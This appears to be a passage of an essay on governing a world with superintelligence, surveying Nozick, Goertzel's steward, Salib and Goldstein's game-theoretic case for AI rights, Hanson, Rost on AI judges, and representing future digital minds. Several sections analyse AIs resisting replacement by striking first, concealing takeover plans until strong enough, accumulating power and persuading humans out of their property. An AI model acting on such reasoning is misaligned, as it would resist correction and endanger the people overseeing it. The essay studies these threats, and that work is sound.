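Nozick thought a protector would emerge even if nobody planned one. He imagined people without a state who hire private agencies to protect them. Sometimes the clients of two agencies quarrel, and the agencies disagree about who is right. If one agency usually wins the resulting fights, clients of the other switch to it. If each wins near its own headquarters, they divide the territory. If they are evenly matched, they eventually agree on a common judge to avoid expensive battles. In each case, nearly everyone in a given area ends up under one legal system.

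Something similar could happen among AIs or among the states that own them. If one kept winning, it would become a singleton. Evenly matched rivals that agreed on a judge would have something closer to a treaty, because each would keep its own strength and could refuse an outrageous ruling. The outcome therefore depends a great deal on how equal the powers are when the fighting stops.

In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, the AI researcher Goertzel (2004) considers deliberately building a protector. He expected that technology might soon let a moderately intelligent person destroy all life on Earth. A "Singularity Steward" could prevent this. This AI would be somewhat smarter than humans, would not try to improve itself, and would depend on humans for its survival. It would study surveillance data from the whole world and stop people from building dangerous technologies, including any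 AI that could compete with it. Under its protection, people might live in small city-states with others who shared their tastes, much as in Nozick's utopia.

Goertzel would combine the steward with a "Global Brain Mindplex", a system that gathers everyone's thoughts, develops them into new ideas and sends these back for people to think about further. Selected scientists would slowly investigate more radical technologies. The steward would allow a move to a posthuman world only if it and the vast majority of humans agreed.

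Everyone would contribute thoughts to this global brain, but the steward would combine them and would have a veto. Goertzel accepted that the steward might sometimes act like a fascist, for instance by altering the brains of rebellious AI researchers. He called it "AI Big Brother" and tentatively preferred a self-improving AI that would promote joy, growth and choice, if research showed that the risks were acceptable. He also thought any steward would probably come from a power bloc pursuing its own interests.

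The steward is a single controller with city-states under it. It also would not work once superintelligence existed, because it would be only somewhat smarter than humans and could not police an AI that was far smarter. Like the MIRI agreement, it is mainly a way to delay superintelligence.

### A community that mistreats its digital minds

Suppose a community of 5,000 people runs a million digital minds on its own computers. The minds work without rest, and the community deletes any that complain. It pays its debts and threatens none of its neighbours. Most of the papers do not discuss such a case, but their general principles suggest who could intervene.

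| Scheme | Who could intervene | When |
|---|---|---|
| Veitas and Weinbaum | Any coalition that wanted to | Whenever it was strong enough |
| *Gaming the Future* | Other players | If the minds count as players and not as property |
| Brin | Rival AIs as accusers, then a referee | If an AI found out and the rules forbade it |
| Nozick | The minimal state | If the minds have the rights of persons |
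| Ramsahoye | The world federation | If the community kept the minds from leaving |
| Goertzel's steward | The steward | If the minds' survival as a group, or humanity's, was at risk |

Much depends on whether the minds count as persons. If they do, the community is holding a million people by force and outsiders may help them, but if they are property, anyone who breaks into the data centre is the aggressor. Voluntary agreement cannot settle this, because the minds would have a say only if they were already recognised as parties. *Gaming the Future* blames cruelty to animals on the lack of any system that makes dealings between species voluntary, and the same reasoning would presumably favour the minds. The community would disagree, so somebody would have to overrule it to protect them.

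The book's main political precedent is the US Constitution, which the book praises for setting institutions against one another and for aiming to prevent tyranny instead of trying to create a perfect society. This precedent is not encouraging for an order without a central authority. The Constitution left slavery to the states for more than seventy years, and slavery ended only after the central government had won a civil war.

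Brin's scheme has an advantage in this case, because a rival AI could earn a reward by discovering the abuse. Under Veitas and Weinbaum's scheme, the minds would depend on some strong coalition taking an interest in them. Goertzel's preferred AI, which promotes joy, growth and choice, would consider what the minds wanted, but when wishes conflicted it would favour the choice that led to more happiness and growth across the universe. It would usually side with a million miserable minds over 5,000 comfortable humans, but not if the minds' work made billions of others happy.

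Nozick's minimal state or Ramsahoye's federation could require communities to let digital minds leave. A human can leave by walking out, but a digital mind has to know that other places exist, get a message to the state or federation, move its data to another computer and find somebody who will pay to run it there. The community also has to delete its own copy, since otherwise one copy of the mind would remain there.

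The community might reply that the minds owe it years of work because it paid to create them. Nozick noticed a similar difficulty with people whose community paid for their education on the understanding that they would stay. If the protector recognised such debts, any community could stop its minds from leaving by charging them enough for their creation.

Finding somewhere for a million refugees is also hard. If other communities had to admit them, a hostile community could take over a neighbour by making ten million loyal copies of one mind and sending them across the border. If other communities could refuse, people with a right to leave might have nowhere to go. The protector could supply computers for the refugees, but it would have to tax some people to help others, which Nozick's minimal state is not allowed to do.

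The case is hardest when no mind wants to leave. Ramsahoye warns that states could manufacture members who have no desire to go. If the community redesigned its minds to love their work and refuse rescue, a right of exit would not help them. Some people would say that the abuse had stopped. Anyone who thinks it has only become harder to see needs a rule about what kinds of minds a community may create. To enforce that rule, the protector would have to inspect data centres everywhere.

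An inspector with that much access and the power to act on what it found could control much else. The East India Company banned the burning of widows in the parts of India it ruled, which Ramsahoye counts as the end of a moral catastrophe, but it could do so only because it had conquered those places. Communities could instead agree on a short list of forbidden acts, inspect one another and use force only jointly, so that no permanent body had its own army. They would still have to enforce this treaty on communities that refused to sign, including the one with the million minds.

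## Could AIs be parties, and would they keep their word to humans?

A party to an agreement needs something of its own to offer and something to lose by breaking its word. Under present law an AI has neither, because the company that made it owns it. The company may copy, alter or delete the AI and keep whatever it earns. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that this makes violence between humans and AIs more likely, and that letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue would make it less likely. Their argument depends only on what each side would gain or lose, not on whether AIs are conscious or deserve anything.

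### Why each side would strike first

The argument covers AIs that have somewhat different goals from humans, can anticipate what others will do, and might win a fight with humanity but could not be sure of it. Salib and Goldstein call these "moderate-power" systems. Humans can switch off weaker systems, and stronger ones could reliably overpower humans. Even a superintelligence might count as moderate-power if it would lose a lot by fighting humans or gain a lot by trading with them.

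Suppose an AI's goals overlap with its owner's by 40%, and a replacement's would overlap by 80%. The owner will want to replace it. The AI can't achieve its goals if it no longer exists, so it has a reason to resist. If it does, the police and perhaps the army would take the owner's side. Neither side can safely stop at a limited attack, because the loser might recover and hit back. Salib and Goldstein give the following payoffs, with the AIs' payoff listed first in each pair. "Ignore" means leaving the other side alone.

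| No rights | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore the AIs, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better for the AIs either way, and the same is true for humans. So both attack and get 1,000, although each would have got 3,000 if both had ignored the other. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening the AIs with punishment would not help, because an AI that already expects its owner to delete it has nothing more to lose.

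### What changes when AIs can trade

One obvious right to grant is protection from deletion and from forced changes to an AI's goals. Humans could still make the AIs work for them, but would have to leave them something:

| Protection only | Humans exploit | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AIs obey** | 1,500, 3,500 | 3,000, 3,000 |

The AIs now do better by obeying exploitative humans than by fighting them, and humans do better by exploiting obedient AIs than by leaving them alone. This is a kind of peace, but it is fragile. The AIs need more than 1,000 to obey, and humans need to keep more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting them, so there has to be more than 4,000 to divide. A one-sided attack is worth 5,000 here, which is enough, but if it were worth only 3,999, no division would work. Humans who stopped exploiting the AIs would also be less safe,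 because the AIs would get 5,000 by attacking them. And since every improvement in the AIs' treatment leaves humans with less, the AIs would expect humans to go back on it.

Trade is different because both sides gain. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing power. A court could enforce thousands of small contracts like this, but it couldn't enforce a promise between humans and AIs not to destroy each other, because a breach might leave no court to hear the case. In the model, each completed trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each side has gained more than the 5,000 it would get from a successful surprise attack.

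| Contract, property and the right to sue | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AIs trade** | 0, 5,000 | Over 5,000 each |

The only change from the first table is that the peaceful outcome is now worth more than 5,000 to each side, up from 3,000. This makes peace the best response to a peaceful opponent. But the best response to an attacker is still to attack, so mutual attack remains stable too. An AI's choice therefore depends on how likely it thinks humans are to attack. If trade is worth 6,000 to each side, the AI should attack if it thinks the chance of a human attack is above 50%. If trade is worth 50,000, it should attack only if it is about 98% sure that humans will. Salib and Goldstein think the law could help by showing AIs that humans intend to cooperate.

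However, the model wrongly assumes that anyone who attacks ends up with 5,000 in total, no matter how much they have already earned by trading. A real attacker would keep those earnings. In the three-round version in the article's appendix, each trade is worth 4 and a successful attack is worth 10. An AI that trades three times finishes with 12, which is more than the 10 the model gives an attacker. But an AI that traded twice, kept the 8 and then attacked successfully would have 18.

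The prospect of future trade, rather than past trade, should therefore keep an AI peaceful. With the main numbers, it must always expect at least 1,667 more trades. Salib and Goldstein say cooperation depends on there being no fixed last round. If everyone could foresee a date after which humans would have nothing left to sell, the danger would begin well before then, because humans would also have a reason to strike while they still could.

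### Shared law instead of shared goals

*Prefer Law to Values* (Hanson 2009) makes a simpler version of this argument. Much like *Gaming the Future*, it concludes that what robots want matters much less if they can get it only by trading. Most of Hanson's law and economics students, when asked, wanted future robots to be weak, stupid and easy to kill. Experts at a workshop after a Singularity conference mostly accepted powerful robots but thought it very important that they have the right values. Hanson thought both groups had missed the point. If you had to move abroad, he argued, you would choose a country by whether you could make a living there and whether people would rob you, not by how its people answered a survey about values.

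Hanson compares humans in a world of vastly more capable robots to pensioners who have retired abroad. They would have few skills to sell and would live on what they owned. Even a tiny share of the economy might be plenty. If humans owned 0.1% of an economy ten thousand times the size of today's, their share would be ten times what the whole world now produces.

One reader asked why engineers who could make robots obey the law would not also give them other good values. Hanson could answer that selfish people mostly obey the law without anyone changing their values, because they gain from it and the police can catch them. But that answer fails if the robots are stronger than the police. Another reader wrote that the law would need an effective way to prevent anyone from centralising power.

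The comparison with pensioners is also a little too reassuring. Workers respect old people's property partly because they expect to grow old themselves. AIs lack this reason to respect humans' property because they don't expect to become human.

### Why people make no bargains with orangutans

Trade seems to make peace between humans more likely. Salib and Goldstein cite research that found less conflict today between Hindus and Muslims in Indian cities where the two groups have a long history of trading. But those groups had similar abilities. People do not bargain with orangutans before clearing their forests to grow palm oil. Orangutans can do things we can't, but nothing we value enough to leave their forests standing in exchange. A superintelligence might see us the same way, without hating us.

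An AI that understood our weaknesses might be able to take what we own without breaking the law, by persuading us to sign it away one contract at a time. This is a problem for any scheme that relies on voluntary exchange, including the property rules in *Gaming the Future*. Most American states let children cancel contracts. Salib and Goldstein mention this rule because today's AIs, like children, sometimes make foolish bargains. Human adults might need the same protection when dealing with a superintelligence.

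One reply, based on comparative advantage, is that even a very capable AI could gain by hiring humans. Salib and Goldstein give the example of Alice, a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 of paid work. Betty would take an hour and charge $300, so Alice saves money by hiring her. Similarly, an AI whose only aim was to find prime numbers might pay humans to look after its servers so that it could use its chips for mathematics.

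This reply works only if the AI is short of something that humans don't need. Suppose a robot uses 10 kilowatt-hours a day to look after the servers, while feeding and housing a human to do the same job takes 50. An AI that was short of energy would use the robot, and Salib and Goldstein accept that it might let humans starve. An AI that was short of chips might prefer the human, until somebody designed a robot that needed hardly any computing power. The reply fails once machines can do every job using less of whatever is scarce than it takes to keep a human alive. That depends more on the price of robots than on how clever the AI is, so it could happen well before AIs are close to all-powerful.

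Salib and Goldstein point out that a more capable AI gives up more when it spends time on work humans could do, so trade with humans could become more valuable to it as the capability gap grows. But the land and energy that humans use would also become more valuable to it. Comparative advantage explains why an AI might prefer hiring humans to ignoring them, but it doesn't explain why the AI wouldn't rob them instead.

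**The cost of a fight.** As in Fearon's example of two people bargaining over $100, the losses from fighting could give an AI a reason to settle. If the AI has probability p of winning, and war destroys a fraction d of all resources, then fighting is worth p(1 − d) of the total to it. It should accept peace as long as humans keep no more than

1 − p(1 − d)

If humans and an AI had even odds of winning a war that would destroy 20% of what was at stake, humans could keep up to 60% in a deal. If the AI were 99% sure to win and war destroyed 5%, they could keep about 6%, and if those figures were 99.9% and 1%, only about 1%. Humans could improve these terms by preparing to wreck advanced chip production if an AI tried to take over, as Salib and Goldstein suggest. This protection disappears if an AI is certain to win before anyone can destroy anything.

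**Rules among AIs.** Hanson hopes that AIs will need law to keep the peace with one another and will use the same law with us. But a strong group can easily have one law for itself and another for everybody else. In the nineteenth century, American courts enforced settlers' property rights while the government took land from Native Americans. His argument can therefore fail even without a gap in intelligence, if the stronger side can tell the two groups apart and does not need the weaker side's consent. It would be stronger if humans and AIs owned companies together, because seizing the human shares would alarm the other shareholders.

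If the gap is large, AIs might not need general laws. The University of Oxford's *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024), a lecture summary, argues that rules are useful to people because we can process only so much information, have biases and find it hard to coordinate in large numbers. Agents without these limits have less reason to value the rule of law. Many copies of one AI could cooperate without contracts if they all had the same goal. AIs with different goals would still have conflicts, however clever they were, but they might settle them with a detailed bargain that left humans out.

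AIs might also leave our property alone because taking it would set a precedent that made them fear for their own. Salib and Goldstein quote a history of the Portuguese Inquisition, which confiscated the wealth of merchants it suspected of secretly practising Judaism. The merchants' lenders could not get their money back, and foreigners became reluctant to do business with the Portuguese.

Suppose humans own 0.1% of everything, and the AIs could take it and divide it in proportion to what each already has. Each AI would become about 0.1% richer. An AI that cares equally about every unit of wealth should refuse if the precedent would add more than 0.1 percentage points to its own chance of losing everything. This threshold falls as the human share shrinks, so the argument from precedent gets stronger. It is especially strong if new AIs keep overtaking old ones, because the strongest AI today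 could be in the humans' position next year.

A precedent of robbing humans would not worry an AI that nobody could ever overtake. Nor would it matter if humans were so far below even the weakest AI that robbing us was no guide to how AIs would treat each other. People do not fear for their own houses when a company clears a forest. The Inquisition is not a very encouraging example either. It carried on despite serious damage to Portuguese trade, since it kept the money and other people bore most of the cost.

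None of these replies applies to a single AI with a decisive strategic advantage. It could take our property and force us to work if our work were still useful to it.

### When an AI is the judge

Contracts also need a judge who can understand them. If the parties include superintelligences, they may want an AI as the judge. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) considers an AI that is far more capable than any human institution but has a limited role under a constitution, such as checking whether states comply with a treaty. Humans can override or dissolve it and must renew its mandate periodically. Rost assumes that the AI at least tries to do what it is supposed to do, and tests the arrangement against six conditions.

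| Condition | What it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can assess the reasons for its decisions | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Accountability | Overseers can demand explanations and impose penalties | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Humans can correct it or shut it down | Depends on technical progress |
| Non-domination | People can effectively contest what it does | Fails, and needs new theory |
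| Subsidiarity | It does only what lower levels of government cannot | Fails, but better institutions might help |
| Resilience | The wider system survives if it breaks down | Fails, but better institutions might help |

Subsidiarity fails because the AI would be better than national governments at almost everything. Each legislature would have good reasons to hand it one more task, and eventually governments would have little left to do. Strict limits on its mandate, enforced by independent judges, might prevent this. Resilience fails because so much depends on one system. Several AIs that checked one another could reduce that risk.

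Better institutions would not be enough for the other two. Rost distinguishes hidden reasoning from reasoning that humans cannot follow. Courts in Wisconsin used a program, COMPAS, to help judge whether offenders would commit more crimes, and its developer kept the method secret. Publishing the method would have solved that problem. With a superintelligence, people might see every step and still not understand it. Rawls held that political power is legitimate only if it rests on reasons that citizens can assess, and no new committee or court can meet that condition if nobody can understand the reasons.

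The idea of non-domination comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who thinks people are unfree if someone has unchecked power to interfere with them, even if that person is kind and never uses it. Governments usually deal with such power by reforming the institution that holds it. Here the power comes from the gap in ability between AIs and humans, which would remain after any reform. Rost concludes that theorists would have to work out what it means to justify a decision to much weaker minds, or for those minds to contest it.

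The gap also makes several safeguards fail at once, because overseers need much the same ability to understand an AI's reasons, judge its performance and contest its decisions. By contrast, when a central bank is secretive, legislators can still question its governors and replace them.

Rost's worry about legitimacy seems less serious where a decision is easier to check than to make. Inspectors can visit a secret data centre that the AI reports, but they have much less evidence to check when it reports that nobody is cheating. Rost suggests limiting such an AI to subjects on which people can judge it by results. That would not solve the problem of domination, because an AI that always gave good answers could still have the power to ignore us.

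### Rights that humans could not take back

An AI that owns property could also gain power without an official role, by spending its earnings on chips, weapons or political influence until it no longer needed to trade with us. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights could make things worse by delaying a fight that humans might have won until humans could no longer win it. They still expect rights to reduce the danger overall. Weak AIs could do little harm with the money, and unbeatable ones would not need it. In their model, the AIs in between would have attacked even without rights.

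The proposal would also attach duties to the rights. AIs would have no right to improve themselves, make copies of themselves without oversight or keep their activities private. Whether they could vote is left open. The law could forbid AIs to buy weapons or influence and require them to keep records of how they use computing power. Courts would set fines by how far an offence helped the AI to escape control, since it might not have harmed anyone yet. Fines are possible if AIs have property to lose, but they work only while courts are strong enough to collect them.

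Another objection is that once AIs are part of everyday business, humans may be unable to agree to take their rights away. Salib and Goldstein reply that if an AI did something terrifying, such as trying to take over and failing, people would quickly unite against sharing the world with AIs. They add that overriding AI rights is less morally troubling if humans granted them only for human safety. They would therefore rather grant rights too early than too late. While humans can still dominate AIs completely, choosing to trade with them means giving something up, which makes it better evidence of good faith than a promise.

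Salib and Goldstein reassure humans by saying that they could revoke AIs' rights in an emergency, but this weakens the rest of the argument, because an AI has a reason to trade peacefully only if it expects to keep its rights. An innocent AI would have to worry that it could lose its rights because of another AI's crime, and might decide to attack first. An AI that was planning a takeover would try not to frighten anyone until it was strong enough to win, and by then it would be too late for humans to unite.

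The promise would be easier to believe if each AI could lose its rights only for its own offences, after a hearing, as human defendants do. The model also treats humanity as a single player, but a promise by American courts would not bind a laboratory in China. Before AIs could rely on such a rule, the states that host them would have to agree on it, including which offences an AI would lose its rights for and who decides.

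## How could posthumans who do not yet exist be represented?

A treaty made before superintelligence might govern far more posthumans and digital minds than humans, but those posthumans and digital minds can't sign it because they don't exist yet. Ordinary treaties also bind people who are not yet born, but those people will resemble the signatories. The terms of this treaty would affect how many posthumans and digital minds there are and what they are like. Allowing free copying could lead to trillions of digital minds, while banning it could lead to hardly any. Whoever builds a digital mind also has to give it some set of desires.

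Present people may be unable to guess what posthumans would want. Bostrom compares us to chimpanzees, who lack the brainpower to understand human ambitions or philosophy. He adds that strange posthuman values might still be ours in one sense. On a theory he takes from the philosopher David Lewis, you value something if you would want to want it once you knew it perfectly and were thinking clearly. We may therefore have values we can't recognize, because we cannot perfectly know experiences our brains cannot have. This gives negotiators a reason to keep options open, but it doesn't help them decide what to write in the treaty.

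### Trustees

One option is to appoint somebody to represent those who do not yet exist, as Wales has done. The *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act* (2015) created a Future Generations Commissioner, who can review how well a public body is protecting future generations, demand information and publish recommendations. The body must respond to the recommendations but need not follow them.

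The Senedd (Welsh Parliament) Equality and Social Justice Committee found mixed results in *Fit for the Future?* (2026), its review of the Act's first ten years. The commissioner told the committee that Wales was not on track to meet the Act's seven goals. The Auditor General thought the Act had changed conversations and some long-term planning, but had not produced the system-wide change its makers intended. Commissioners had used their power of review only twice by then. The *Section 20 Review* (2026) from the commissioner's office, Future Generations Wales, appears to be the third use.

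Funding is part of the problem. An economist told the committee that the office gets £1.6 million a year to guide a public sector that spends almost £30 billion. Ministers control the office's budget, although the commissioner is supposed to scrutinise them. The office has still had some influence. Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, said that the threat of a review had sometimes been enough to make a public body act.

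Israel tried a stronger version, in which the commissioner could delay legislation. Two researchers told the committee that this power led to the post being abolished after one term. The committee proposed something in between for Wales. The commissioner would be able to take public bodies to court, and parliament would take over from ministers in appointing the commissioner and funding the office.

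Trustees under a treaty would need at least that much independence, because the parties could benefit from ignoring them. But if the parties could not dismiss trustees, they would be stuck with any bad ones, and the beings those trustees represented would not yet exist to complain.

A trustee also has to know what those beings need. Future Generations Wales' *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) opens with a foreword by an invented ten-year-old from 2050, who thanks people today for the clean air. Inventing the child's views does little harm, since a Welsh child in 2050 will almost certainly want clean air. It would be much harder to guess whether a digital mind would want privacy, a long life or a million copies of itself.

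Different future beings may also want opposite things, so one trustee could not easily represent them all. In *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres*, the Welsh office asks for a pause that might well benefit future humans in Wales, but future digital minds would have to live in data centres.

### Seats, shares and AI stand-ins

If a governing council reserved seats for posthumans, trustees would have to fill those seats and vote until posthumans exist, so reserving seats does not solve the problem of representing them. Reserving resources is easier, because people can set something aside for future minds without knowing what those minds will do with it.

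In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) discuss "super-beneficiaries", beings that get far more well-being from the same resources than humans can. They compare giving everything to humans, giving everything to super-beneficiaries, and giving super-beneficiaries 99.99% and humans 0.01%. For someone who wants to maximize total well-being, the last option is 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. They suggest it may also be more than 90% as good for ordinary humans as keeping everything, because the economy would be so much larger than today's.

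In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively suggest minimum shares for humans, which might be a quadrillionth of all accessible resources for each person or about 10% for humanity as a whole. Even a quadrillionth would give each person between 1,000 and 100,000 stars, based on estimates cited by Bostrom and colleagues of 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ reachable stars. The shares of eight billion people would add up to less than 0.001% of the total.

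Present humans could therefore leave nearly everything to future minds and still be extremely rich. The difficulty is preserving this reserve until those minds exist, because the parties guarding it would gain by using it themselves. Keeping it far away might help, since nobody could use resources in distant galaxies soon, though somebody might still claim them early. Bostrom and Shulman point out that people who care about total well-being do not mind where or when it occurs, so most of the resources set aside to satisfy them could be in such galaxies.

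An AI could also try to predict what future minds would say and speak for them in negotiations. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a superintelligence that learns people's preferences, and how they will change, well enough to take them into account without asking. That AI can observe the humans whose preferences it predicts, and even coherent extrapolated volition starts from people who are alive. An AI speaking for posthumans would have to predict the preferences of minds that nobody has built yet.

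Choosing a treaty by predicting what future posthumans will prefer is circular, because the treaty affects what they prefer. Suppose one draft would lead to minds that love company, and another to minds that love solitude. Each population might prefer the draft that produced it. Even a perfect model of both populations would then give the negotiators no way to choose between the drafts.

AI stand-ins might be more useful for short-term predictions. If new kinds of mind appeared every month, each party's model could predict what next month's minds would think of the treaty, and the parties could ask those minds once they existed. This would expose inaccurate models, but it would not reveal whether the minds' makers had designed them to give convenient answers.

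Bostrom and colleagues also describe the danger of a "super-persuader", an AI that could talk almost any human into almost any deal. They suggest that a human's consent might count only if the human had a qualified AI adviser. Negotiators facing a very capable stand-in for posthumans would need their own advisers. It also seems safer to treat stand-ins as witnesses than to let them vote.

### Letting new minds join

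Many treaties allow states to join later, and a treaty could give the same right to any new kind of mind that asked. This would let posthumans represent themselves instead of relying on trustees or models.

Someone would have to decide which new beings qualified for representation. Bostrom and Shulman propose that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience should have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. This principle clearly covers an accurate emulation of a human brain, but it is less helpful for a mind unlike any human's. The existing parties would also be tempted to admit allies and reject rivals, so an independent tribunal would probably do better than a vote among them.

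The tribunal would also have to work quickly. To a mind running a thousand times faster than a human brain, a one-year admission process would feel like a thousand years. Other applicants might be deleted while they waited. Shulman and Bostrom expect that companies could come under pressure to delete "obsolete" minds and use the hardware for newer ones.

A ban on deleting applicants would protect them, but a company could then fill the world's computers by submitting a billion applications. It would take less computing power to require the owner to save a copy of each applicant and run it again if the application succeeded. Bostrom and Shulman suggest saving early AIs in a similar way, so that people could later compensate them for restrictions imposed for safety.

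### When voters can copy themselves

Suppose the treaty admits digital minds and gives each of them one vote. A group of 1,000 copies doubles every month. After a year there are about four million of them, only 0.05% of the electorate. After 22 months they have a third of the votes. A month later there are

1,000 × 2²³ ≈ 8.4 billion

copies, more than the world's 8 billion humans. After 24 months they have a two-thirds majority and could probably amend the treaty. If copies vote as the original would, elections go to whoever can afford the most copies.

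Welfare payments would fail in a similar way. A basic income of $40,000 a year for 8 billion people would cost $320 trillion. If the same fund were split equally among people and copies, each would get about $19,500 a year after 23 months and less than $300 after 30 months.

Bostrom and colleagues describe three choices for a democracy in this position. It can deny some persons an equal vote, restrict the creation of new voters, or accept that people can buy political power by making copies. The main remedies have different strengths:

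| Remedy | Does it stop vote-buying? | Does it prevent poverty? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed vote for each lineage | Yes | No | Members of large lineages have almost no say |
| Votes weighted by speed | Only by slow, cheap copies | No | Minds that can afford fast hardware get more votes |
| Limits on copying | Yes, if everyone obeys | Partly | Less reproductive freedom, and inspection of private computers |
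| An endowment for each new mind | No, but it raises the price | Yes | Only those with money can create minds |

Under one version of voting by lineage that Bostrom and colleagues describe, a voter who creates a new voter has to share the original vote with it, so nobody could gain power by copying themselves. In their example, each copy would end up with about one 8.4-millionth of a vote, and the whole group would still have 1,000 votes.

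The rule would be unpopular if it applied to human children. A couple with four children would eventually share two votes among six people, while each member of a childless couple would keep a full vote. The parties could exempt biological children because they arrive slowly. But digital copies might also grow apart over a century, and they would still have to share a vote with relatives they disagreed with.

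It is also unclear what to do about an AI with no obvious parent. If thousands of engineers trained it on the writing of millions of people, hardly anyone would agree on whose vote it should share. The tribunal could give each new kind of mind its own block of votes, but companies would then have a reason to invent new kinds.

Hanson suggests giving more votes to minds that run on faster computers. Running a mind twice as fast takes roughly twice the hardware, at least up to very high speeds. A thousand slow minds would therefore cost about the same as one mind that runs a thousand times faster, and would have the same number of votes. This removes the advantage of making many slow copies, but it ties votes to computing power and so to money.

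Shulman and Bostrom argue that limits on copying need not discriminate against digital minds. They point out that if humans could turn garden waste into a baby every few minutes, societies would probably restrict that too. But the limits would have to apply everywhere, because a country without them could produce more workers and voters than its neighbours.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that anyone who wants to create a mind could be required to first set aside enough money to give it an adequate life. Society might also allow some minds without such an endowment, as long as the population grew no faster than the economy. Endowments would do much more to prevent poverty than to stop someone from creating a majority of voters. If each endowment were $10,000, creating enough minds to outvote humanity would cost about $80 trillion, roughly the world's annual output in 2017. If the economy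 grew 75-fold, that sum would be only about 1.3% of a year's output, which a rich state could afford.

A fixed vote for each lineage and an endowment for each new mind seem to work best together. The population could then grow without anyone gaining control of the treaty by creating more minds, although the parties would still have to catch people who created minds secretly.

These remedies deal only with claims that depend on the number of minds. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* objects that Shulman and Bostrom define super-beneficiaries by how much each one benefits from resources, but then count fast reproduction as a way to create them. If one mind could benefit a million times more than a human from the same resources, a treaty limit on copying would not weaken its claim. A fixed minimum share for humans would protect them whether the competing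 claim came from many minds or from one.

### Can anyone complain about being created?

Suppose the parties are choosing between a lax rule and a strict one. Under the lax rule, companies will create a million minds with fairly good lives. Under the strict rule, they will create a million different minds with much better lives. The parties choose the lax rule because it is slightly cheaper.

It's hard to see which of the minds could say that this harmed them, because they are glad to be alive and would not have existed under the strict rule. This is the non-identity problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous. It arises for humans too, because large policies change who meets whom and so which children are born.

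Some philosophers conclude that we have no duty to create beings who would have better lives. Shulman and Bostrom quote Jan Narveson's slogan that "morality is about making people happy, not making happy people". A strict version of this view implies that we have no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations, a conclusion most people reject.

A better answer is that a choice can be wrong even if it leaves no particular person worse off. The parties knew that somebody would live under their treaty, and they could have given those beings much better lives while giving up little themselves. This answer is weaker when the choice also affects how many beings will exist. If the lax rule led to two million fairly good lives and the strict rule to one million very good ones, people who accept the answer could still disagree about which rule to choose.

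The non-identity problem also applies only to decisions made before a mind exists. Once the mind exists, the parties' decisions about whether to admit it to the treaty or raise its income make that same mind better or worse off. A digital mind may therefore be unable to say that the original treaty harmed it, but it can object whenever the parties refuse to improve the terms. For a treaty that can be amended, these objections probably include most of the complaints that matter.

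The problem also does not excuse creating lives that are worse than nothing. Bostrom and Shulman think that creators should design and treat minds so that those minds are likely to approve of having been created. But they do not think approval is enough, since a maker could design a mind to consent to misery. They also warn against creating minds that would probably suffer and still be glad to exist.

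The parties might be tempted to design posthumans who approve of the treaty. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a large majority of happy digital minds who wanted to protect humans could keep the arrangement stable. They ask whether we would accept the same thing for children, and admit that many people would object to genetically engineering children to be loyal to their parents.

They see two differences. A programmer has to choose some preferences, whereas parents can leave a child's genes alone. It might also be possible to give a digital mind a preference for respecting humans without causing inner conflict. The first point is right, but it does not mean that programmers may choose whatever suits them. Parents have to choose a school for their child, but it would be wrong to choose one because it paid them a commission.

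### What the drafters could settle now

Bostrom and colleagues offer criteria for judging policies on superintelligence. They ask how superintelligence should change a person's priorities, whatever those are today, rather than starting from one moral theory. For example, it matters little whether a poor state gives 0.1% of its output in foreign aid or nothing, but it would matter enormously if the state became so rich that 0.1% would give everyone in the world an excellent life. They call the willingness to give at least this much "epsilon-magnanimity".

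The criteria come under four headings. The last column shows one way to apply them to future minds.

| Heading | What a good policy should do | What a treaty could include |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Reach safe superintelligence reasonably soon, without catastrophe or chaos | Growth in the number of minds that institutions can cope with |
| Allocation | Benefit everyone exposed to the risk, spare a little for minor values, avoid sudden shifts in wealth and power | A minimum share for humans and a reserve for later minds |
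| Population | Prevent the mistreatment of digital minds and coordinate decisions to create new ones | Endowments and rules about copying |
| Process | Make wise and fast decisions, and adapt old principles | Quick admission and few permanent terms |

The allocation criteria mainly protect people who already exist, because they call for benefits to everyone who is alive at the transition or could be harmed by it. Minds created later are not in the first group, and the non-identity problem makes it hard to say that the transition harmed them, so their protection depends mostly on the population criteria.

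Bostrom and Shulman advise against making too many permanent choices early, especially choices that could remove the desire to reverse them. A treaty could follow this advice by making only a few guarantees permanent: nobody may create a mind that is likely to be miserable, every new mind gets an endowment, any mind that asks to join gets a hearing, and humans keep a small share of resources. Later members could change everything else through the treaty's amendment procedure.

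Even this may assume too much about what future minds will be like. *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* argues that Bostrom and Shulman are trying to adapt the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to a world in which its basic categories will no longer make sense. For example, if minds constantly merge and split, nobody can say how many endowments their creator owes. A ban on creating misery should stay workable for longer, because it does not depend on counting minds.

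### A constitution for superintelligence

Another proposal is to write a constitution that would guide superintelligences directly and not rest on human interests alone. It builds on a letter to future AIs that Chakrabarti (2025) adapted from an earlier one by James Miller and others. Chakrabarti asks AIs to spare humanity and tries to give reasons that would appeal to an AI with no affection for us.

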